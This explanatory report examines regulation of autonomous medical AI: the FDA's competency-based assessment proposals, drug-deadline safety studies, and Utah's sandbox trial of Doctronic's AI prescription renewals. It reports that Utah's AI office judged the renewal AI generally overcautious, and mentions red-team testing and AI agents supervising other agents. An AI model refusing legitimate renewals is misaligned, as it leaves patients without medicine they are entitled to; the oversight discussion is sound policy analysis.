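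Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the two axes do not settle whether a product is a device at all, how much evidence each position requires, or how the positions relate to the three risk classes. A developer still cannot work out from the axes what an application would cost. The wait for answers could be long. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its final guidance on change control plans for them in 2025.

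### Testing software as if it were a clinician

Nobody can test a system on every question a patient might ask. The FDA reasons that medical schools have the same problem with doctors, who qualify by passing examinations and then working under supervision. It therefore suggests a two-stage "competency-based" assessment, and cites Bergman and co-authors' licensing proposal among its sources.

The first stage is benchmarking, a large set of tests without real patients. Innolitics lists ten abilities that the tests could cover, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and working equally well for different groups of patients. A system would also score lower if it refused too many reasonable requests. For agents, the FDA adds the ability to plan safely, to notice when another program returns an error, and to stop for human approval before an irreversible step.

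The second stage is clinical confirmation. The least demanding version runs the software on old patient data. In a "shadow deployment", the software runs during real care but clinicians do not see its output. Companies could also test the software on actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or run a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial. The software's performance might be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The company would have to test the finished product, because the same underlying model can behave differently with different instructions and safeguards.

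The proposal that would speed deployment most is for the FDA to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies would repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. This approach applies Gans's argument for learning through use to a single product. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, argues that studies before sale can bankrupt a company and test only one version of a product that will soon change. Innolitics has an obvious commercial interest, but its point about changing products is sound.

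Small studies can miss rare harms. If none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of patients. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients. Monitoring can miss rare harms too. Suppose a device makes a serious mistake in one conversation per 1,000, and clinicians review a random 1,000 of its 100,000 conversations. About 100 patients receive bad advice, and there is a 37% chance that the reviewers see none of those cases. Accepting smaller studies in exchange for monitoring is safe only if reviewers concentrate on the riskiest conversations, hospitals report harm, and someone can switch the device off quickly.

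Responsibility for that is unsettled, particularly when the underlying model belongs to another company that may update it without warning. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. It acknowledges that developers have little incentive to do so.

### The debate over the proposals

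The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. One dispute is over how much force the two axes should have. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the axes are useful for deciding what evidence a company needs but should not become a new classification system. The Chamber warns that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design products around the categories instead of the risks. This warning is credible because the decision-support exemption already gives manufacturers a reason to do that. The Chamber also objects to ranking software as riskier merely because patients use it. It would judge risk by what happens between the output and the treatment, including whether a qualified person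 checks the output.

Doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who is held responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Shortly before the FDA published its paper, the AMA had called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Making developers liable would probably slow some launches, but it could speed up adoption by hospitals that now fear being blamed for a product they cannot inspect.

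The comparison with clinicians has several critics. The Chamber wants the FDA to test specific tasks, because the word "competency" implies a general, human-like ability that the software may not have. Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, opposes treating agents as licensed clinicians. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States license doctors, and Utah has already let software renew prescriptions under its own agreement.

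There are also practical reasons to doubt the comparison. An examination for doctors works partly because a person who passes it can be expected to have ordinary judgement that the questions do not test. A language model can pass and still fail at something no doctor would get wrong. It may also have seen the questions during training, a problem the FDA acknowledges with public benchmarks. A fault in a popular agent affects all its users at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. These are reasons to test agents more heavily than doctors and to retest them after every update. Examinations would still at least let the FDA compare products on the same tasks.

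Some people outside the device industry support closer monitoring after sale but also want the FDA to oversee more products. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the paper's focus on monitoring. She also considers commercial chatbots, which the FDA does not currently oversee, one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

### Generative and agentic devices so far

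The US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI. But according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the FDA had cleared UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults manage insulin, on 23 December 2025. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc's maker calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a large language model.

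The two statements may differ only in what counts as a generative device. In UpDoc, the language model talks with the patient and records blood glucose, meals and symptoms. A separate part of the software then applies a physician's written dosing instructions, according to the FDA's decision summary as described in IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. The department may not regard UpDoc as a generative device, because the model does not choose the dose. UpDoc's clearance shows that a company can get an agent through the 510(k) route if it lets the agent act freely only in the conversation, but not that the FDA would clear a model that decides on treatment.

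A few products without FDA authorization have gone further. Under a small pilot called TEMPO, the FDA lets companies sell certain digital health devices while they collect data for a later application, instead of requiring that data before sale. One is Limbic's Unpacked, an AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Innolitics considers it the first generative device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge. The FDA has also given several generative products "breakthrough" status, which gives companies closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell. These products include a patient-facing application from RecovryAI and tools that draft reports on chest X-rays.

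The government is also paying for a more ambitious agent. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds high-risk health research, runs a programme called ADVOCATE to develop an agent that cares for people with heart disease around the clock and to obtain FDA authorization for it. A second AI agent is supposed to supervise the first once patients are using it. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether supervisory agents could do some of the monitoring after sale. They could solve the sampling problem by reading every conversation, but only if they do not miss the same errors as the agent they supervise. If ADVOCATE succeeds, later companies could cite its product as a precedent, as EyeArt's maker could cite IDx-DR.

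In the European Union, makers of medical software gain less by keeping a clinician involved than they do in the United States. Under EU device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally at least a medium-risk device, even when a doctor makes the decision, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI devices that need this assessment. The Act as passed applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Oscar Freyer and colleagues at the Dresden University of Technology argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that the existing framework does not suit agents whose tasks are broad and changeable. They suggested that regulators could use enforcement discretion in the short term, create voluntary alternative routes to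 market later, and in the long term treat agents more like medical professionals, who gain autonomy as they prove themselves. The FDA's paper cites their work, so the idea of assessing software as if it were a doctor has European as well as American origins.

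## Does a slower review make a product safer? Evidence from drug deadlines

The FDA has authorized too few autonomous AI products for anyone to measure whether a longer review makes them safer. Drugs offer much better evidence because the agency has approved more than a thousand new ones since 1950, Congress has changed the pace of review, and researchers can check which drugs later caused safety problems.

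### The bargain of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to review drugs it would eventually approve. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress and the industry. Companies pay fees, the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers, and in return it has to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline for a standard drug was originally 12 months after the company submitted its application, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. For a "priority" drug, which promises a significant improvement on existing treatments, it was 6 months. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff. The FDA now depends heavily on fees, and Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) puts the taxpayers' share of the drug programme's budget at 35%.

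The 1992 Act set review deadlines but also paid for more reviewers, so comparing drugs approved before and after it cannot isolate the effect of the deadlines. Among drugs reviewed under a deadline, however, the date of the deadline is unrelated to how dangerous the drug is. If reviewers rush to meet it, drugs approved in the last weeks before the deadline should cause more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. This comparison is close to an experiment, though nobody assigns drugs to the last weeks at random.

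The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and found that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the Act there was no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress shortened the deadline.

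### Drugs approved at the last minute

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn first linked these peaks to safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

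The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the agency's drug centre, called the difference between the two sets of data "considerable". He also pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. That makes the comparison group small and possibly unusual. Some of the drugs in it were approved late because the FDA had first rejected them and the company had done more work, so they had received more than a longer review.

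Carpenter stood by the finding and revisited it in 2012 with three new co-authors and a longer sample, promising to publish the data and code. Their main analysis covers 337 drugs and adjusts for the disease, the company's experience, and the drug's novelty and priority status. The intervals below are calculated from their published coefficients and standard errors.

| Later event | Drugs approved in the last two months, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
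|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Maker stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them is very uncertain, and moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change it a lot. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say roughly this happened. They report several clear errors in the 2012 data and argue that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The economists were defending their own agency's record, but that doesn't affect whether the data were wrong.

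*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 Act. That counts against the view that faster review made drugs in general more dangerous. It is compatible with Carpenter's result, because the extra reviewers could have improved the average review while the deadline made some reviews worse.

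A 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues, summarised in Patient Care Online's *Drug Safety, Post-FDA Approval*, found that about a third of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 had a new safety problem after approval. Safety events were almost twice as frequent among drugs approved close to their review deadline. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. The FDA probably reviews easy cases faster, so the second result does not prove that speed is harmless. But the two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each additional month of review makes a drug safer.

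### Rushing without a formal deadline

Regulators also hurry without a legal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that 18.6% of approvals in a sample from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia. In the United States and Europe, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months.

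This avoids some of the problems with the PDUFA studies, because a December approval can fall at any point in a review. The researchers also checked whether drugs that are harder to review are more common at the end of the year. December's drugs were no more novel than others, and drugs that were likely to get a December decision based only on their application date had no more adverse effects. The measure of adverse effects is weak because anyone can report a suspected side effect, many people never do, and a popular drug gets more reports. The American result holds up after an adjustment for popularity, but the main estimate for December is only marginally significant there.

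Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They multiply 77 drugs approved in December by 1,200 reports each, take 20% of that as the excess, and count the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. This assumes that the drug caused every reported death, which nobody has established. They concede that looser review could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

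### The cost of a slow answer

Economists have argued since the 1970s that regulators are too cautious. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval for their claims that a new drug works. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) compared the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs with the benefits they lost because good drugs never appeared. It found that the lost benefits were much larger, and that the net effect was like a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. Peltzman's counts, reproduced in a Stanford University course handout, show new chemical entities falling from 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970. The estimate depends on how much of that fall the law caused, since companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries. The political scientist Seidman described the policy community's reception of such studies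 as "exceedingly chilly".

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) provides the best-known estimate for PDUFA itself. It found that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The second figure seems to overstate the harm, because it attributes every withdrawal to PDUFA and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

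Both figures need careful reading. The researchers estimated an economic gain of $14 billion to $31 billion from sales data, then converted it into years of life at what works out as $100,000 each. They did not count patients who lived longer. The gain includes $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies. The consumers' share alone, $7 billion to $20 billion, converts to 70,000 to 200,000 years of life, and the lower end is not far above 56,000.

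The upper limit on the harm is also less extreme than it sounds, because it relies on voluntary reports to the FDA. One of the withdrawn drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States, of which about 44% would have been fatal. At the lower estimate, Vioxx alone would exceed the 56,000 limit if each person who died lost more than about a year and a half of life. An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower FDA would have refused the drug. Still, the calculation shows that harm from one widely used product can determine whether a faster system saves lives on balance.

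Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that studies of the FDA are incomplete if they ignore the unsafe and ineffective treatments, outside the agency's control, that people use heavily while they wait for it to approve something better. This risk displacement adds to the harm from a slow review. Mulligan also finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020.

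### Time spent testing and time spent waiting

The two literatures seem to contradict each other partly because "delay" covers several stages. A company runs trials, which take years. It then submits an application of up to 100,000 pages, which may sit in a queue until a reviewer is free. Reviewers look for problems and ask the company about them, and sometimes the FDA consults an outside committee. The agency and the company then agree on the label, which tells doctors the dose, the risks and who should not take the drug.

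While a drug waits in the queue, nobody learns more about it unless people elsewhere are using it and reporting what happens, as Pittsburgh's doctors did with ordering software that other hospitals installed later. The user fees paid for staff, so they could shorten the queue without shortening the review. The drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The extra staff are probably why approvals could become faster without an obvious rise in warnings.

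Deadlines put the most pressure on the last steps of a review. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, in which FDA staff worried about rushing to finalise labels and having too little time to consult advisers. The researchers also found that drugs under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Even if approval was the right decision, a rushed label can harm people by leading doctors to prescribe the drug at the wrong dose or to the wrong patients. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this mechanism is preliminary.

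If a side effect does not appear in the trial data, reviewers will not find it by reading the data for another two months. Finding it would take more patients or a longer trial. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that priority drugs and drugs that already carried a boxed warning were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Little else that was easy to quantify in the FDA's files predicted these problems.

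Let *b* be the number of deaths a product would prevent in each month of use, *t* the extra months before approval, *q* the chance that the extra work finds and fixes a problem, and *H* the number of deaths the problem would otherwise cause. The delay saves lives on average if *qH* is greater than *bt*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug would prevent 20 deaths a month. Five months in a queue would lead to 100 deaths and prevent none, because no one is reviewing the drug and *q* is zero. Another month of work on the label would lead to 20 deaths, but if it had a 10% chance of correcting a dose that would kill 300 people, it would prevent 30 deaths on average, for a net saving of 10 lives.

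The US FDA promises reviews in one to two months under a voucher programme that made its first awards in October 2025. Representative Auchincloss has complained to the agency that it did not explain how it chose the winners. A fast review could be safe if enough experienced people set aside other work to do it, but the companies whose applications they set aside would wait longer.

Asking for fewer trials is different because it removes evidence. The FDA has generally read the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful randomized trials, but since 1997 it has been able to accept one plus confirmatory evidence, according to *Outrage of the Month* (Steinbrook, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Public Citizen. At the usual statistical standard, a useless drug passes one trial by luck about once in 40 attempts, but passes two about once in 1,600. A second trial also puts more patients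 on the drug under close observation, which makes side effects more likely to be detected.

### How far drugs resemble AI agents

A drug is the same molecule ten years after approval, so its original trial still applies, but an AI agent may run on a new model within months. Queues are worse for agents than for drugs because, by the time a reviewer opens the file, the company may want to sell a different version from the one it tested. Short tests after each update would also be a better use of reviewers' time than one long review.

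Harm from a drug can take years to surface. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research in which only half of new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. With an AI agent, a hospital can log everything it does and compare its doses with a doctor's the same evening. If the agent is making mistakes, the company can switch it off or restore the previous version for every customer at once, whereas a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. Under the rule above, this faster detection and correction lowers *H*, and so reduces the delay worth accepting before sale.

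That advantage has limits. Restoring the old software does not undo an overdose. A log records that the agent renewed a prescription, but the patient's stroke three weeks later may be in another hospital's records, and someone has to connect the two. A regulator's legal powers do not guarantee that anyone will. In 2007 Congress let the FDA demand studies and label changes after approval, yet AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, across 560 drugs, the time to the first safety action did not change significantly overall.

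The deadline studies apply more directly to how reviewers behave. Device reviews also have deadlines, and an agent's equivalent of a drug label is the description of which patients it may treat, what it may do alone and when it must call a human. If reviewers settle those limits in the final days before a deadline, they are likely to rush the part that matters most once nobody is approving each of the agent's steps.

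## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents. The state signed a contract with the company under Utah's regulatory sandbox, promising not to enforce certain rules against it for a year. Legislators did not change the law on prescribing. The contract sets out what the AI may be used for, as a label does for a drug.

Doctronic argues that routine renewals waste doctors' time and that patients go without medicine while they wait. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew long-standing prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A video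 visit with a Doctronic doctor costs $39 and an AI renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

### What the contract waives

Despite its title, the draft agreement is the signed version, dated 23 and 24 October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which acts against people who practise medicine without a licence, also signed it. The Division agreed not to enforce:

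- the ban on unlicensed practice, when the AI authorizes a renewal;
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient;
- the rules on professional conduct, against a clinician who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no contact with the patient.

Other laws still apply, including federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue.

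The AI may renew only the drugs on a list, which originally had 192 entries for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. The list also omits insulin, warfarin and lithium, which can be dangerous if the dose is slightly wrong. But it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. The state has since removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

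Liability is less clear than the contract suggests. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state now prohibits companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against the AI's mistakes or cover the cost themselves. It also emphasises that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but the Division has agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctor merely for being the named prescriber.

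Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, and any complaints. It must also report any harm it learns of from a renewal, but it does not have to contact every patient afterwards to find out.

The state or the company can end the trial at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix the failure, the agreement is void and the Division can enforce the ordinary rules again. The first 12 months ended in October 2026, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the trial as still running on 1 December, so the state has presumably granted one.

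### One renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose that a patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. The contract sets out the following steps:

1. The patient creates an account. Doctronic must disclose its name and contact details, that the patient is dealing with generative AI, how it will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. The patient has to acknowledge this before going on.
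2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The AI searches Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If a doctor has changed the dose since the date on the bottle, the case goes to a Doctronic doctor.
4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
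5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacist receives the order with a note that an AI produced it, and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The AI must also call a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complicated or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

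The process depends heavily on what the patient says. Lisinopril can harm the kidneys, so doctors check them with blood tests. The AI asks whether the patient has had the right tests, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper found nothing in public materials to show that it can see the results. The paper notes that the system's rules can't escalate a case based on data it doesn't see.

In May the state considered whether to require access to the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the AI's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison because a doctor who renews a prescription between other tasks may not open the record either. The office later listed better use of health records among its improvements to the trial in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*,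 a set of slides for the medical licensing board.

### How doctors step back

The contract reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Which renewals | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | Originally the first 250 patients; now the first 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
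| Three | All later renewals | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Under the original threshold, the whole system could have left phase one after little more than one renewal per listed drug. Switching to separate groups is therefore a substantial improvement. The state must also approve each group's move to phase two.

However, the contract sets no pass mark. For example, it requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't specify how often they must agree before the AI can send prescriptions by itself. According to the state's more recent description of its sandbox, companies ordinarily have to reach a numerical agreement rate to advance.

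Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), though the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Most groups are probably still in phase one, because the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September and at most two groups could have reached 250.

The drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic drugs. If these classes are the groups, all nine would need a total of 2,250 renewals to leave phase one. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take almost three years, about as long as the state can let the trial run. Low use is therefore limiting the pace of deployment, along with the review.

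### What the results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from a small sample over the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 100 cases, both therefore favoured renewal in about 66, and the doctor disagreed with a recommended renewal in six or seven. Doctors would probably have renewed some of the 28 that the AI did not recommend, because the state's AI office considers the system generally overcautious.

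After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the early disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

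The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, which gives them a reason to be lenient. They may also go along with a recommendation because the AI has already made it. If they rely on the AI's interview with the patient, they cannot catch what the patient forgot to mention. Agreement will also be high if doctors renew almost everything. If they would have renewed 91% of all requests, an AI that picked requests to renew at random would also score 91%. The AI office made a more useful comparison when it told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

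In October 2026 the radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter, which is far below the 72% in the earlier results. Many requests may have failed before the AI could make a recommendation, for example because the drug was not on the list.

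Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians were still reviewing the figures for the state in November. The reviewed renewals included 13 with safety concerns where both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. That is about 2% if doctors reviewed 600 renewals, or 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. In phase one, a doctor can stop such a renewal before the patient gets the drug. In phase three, at least nine out of ten such renewals would fall outside the monthly sample.

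### What a few hundred cases can rule out

As with small device studies, if doctors review *n* renewals and find no serious error, the true error rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a bound statisticians call the rule of three. The chance of finding no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and falls to 5% when *np* ≈ 3.

| Renewals reviewed with no serious error | Upper limit for the error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
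|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one for one group) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two for one group) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 2,250 (phase one for nine groups) | 0.13% | 130 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Phase one is a good test for common errors but not for rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake in one renewal out of 50, there would be a 99% chance of seeing at least one in 250 cases. If it made one in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none.

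These limits hold only if doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limits double. The reviewed cases must also resemble later ones, but 250 renewals of drugs for the heart and circulation might include very few patients with poor kidney function. Strictly, the count should start again whenever the company changes the underlying model.

The sampling in phase three would be slow to find errors that the earlier phases missed. If the AI made one serious error a month, doctors checking 5–10% of renewals would find one every 10 to 20 months on average.

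Whether a given limit is good enough depends on how often doctors make serious errors in ordinary renewals. An upper limit of 0.5% would be reassuring if that rate were 1%, but not if it were 0.05%. The contract does not require anyone to measure it.

### The medical board's demand for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter asking for the trial's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the trial only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, also expressed concern and urged the board to press for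 strong safeguards and oversight by doctors.

The state refused within a day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the trial already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted it before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that board members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

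The state's main argument is convincing for phase one, but it doesn't address the board's concern about renewals without a doctor, which begin in phase two. The officials promised that the AI would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" first, but didn't say what error rate would stop it. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals.

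### The FDA and federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules, and ABC News reports that both state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But an AI that renews prescriptions by itself doesn't fit the FDA's exemption for decision-support software. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

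The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets the trial continue but does not settle whether it is lawful, and the agency could still decide to intervene. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a legal analysis on JD Supra, warns companies in sandboxes that their obligations may change as federal expectations develop.

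Putting a doctor's name on each prescription may help the trial comply with federal limits on prescribing, because a licensed person formally issues the order. This justification will weaken in phase three, when doctors review no more than a tenth of the renewals.

### More companies and a draft law

In October 2026 Utah added three companies to its trial, which already included Doctronic and Legion Health, a company that renews mental health prescriptions. August AI will also handle renewals, and Expect Fitness will assess patients and plan pelvic floor therapy. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and prescribe approved skin treatments, with three stages of review by doctors and prices from $4.99 a month. Nolla's trial goes further than Doctronic's because no doctor has already chosen the drug, though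 a mistake with an acne cream is usually less serious than one with a heart drug.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), starts its 12 months when patients can first use the service, whereas Doctronic lost more than two months of its term before launch. But Nolla's contract protects patients' legal remedies less broadly than Doctronic's. It mentions only people who suffer physical harm, and makes an exception for the rules the state has waived.

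The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Outside evaluators will join the clinicians who already examine new proposals before approval. The AI office had about 40 proposals waiting when it asked the medical board for help.

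On 24 November the office published a draft law that would keep autonomous clinical AI inside the sandbox. Nonalgorithmic reports that no sandbox agreement could waive malpractice liability, and that a patient could sue the developer of an autonomous system as a health care provider. The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output before it reaches the patient, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking afterwards or checking only a sample would not count, so Doctronic's phases two and three would be autonomous under the law. Even phase one might not qualify as meaningful review if the doctor cannot see the necessary blood results.

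### Could the evidence have stopped the trial?

The staged release produced evidence that the state could act on. The state raised the threshold for phase two, removed two drugs and had the company clarify its terms on liability. If the AI had often made serious errors in phase one, doctors would probably have discovered this within a few hundred cases and stopped most of the affected renewals, so the phase provided a safety margin against common errors at little risk to patients.

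The trial is much weaker as a test of whether the AI should work alone. It has no pass mark, so officials can treat almost any agreement rate as good enough. A few hundred cases are also too few to rule out rare serious errors. The state approved more companies before its volunteers had finished checking Doctronic's figures, so a bad result could not have influenced that decision.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that a sandbox also tests the existing rules, because it reveals which steps protect patients and which only add delay. To find this out, Utah would need to compare AI renewals with ordinary ones. It could randomly assign willing patients to one or the other, have independent doctors judge both from the full medical record without knowing which was which, and check for hospital visits in the following months.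 The state would also need to decide in advance which result would end the trial. The two health systems that joined in October have the records needed for such a comparison.

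## Medicare's AI-assisted prior authorization program

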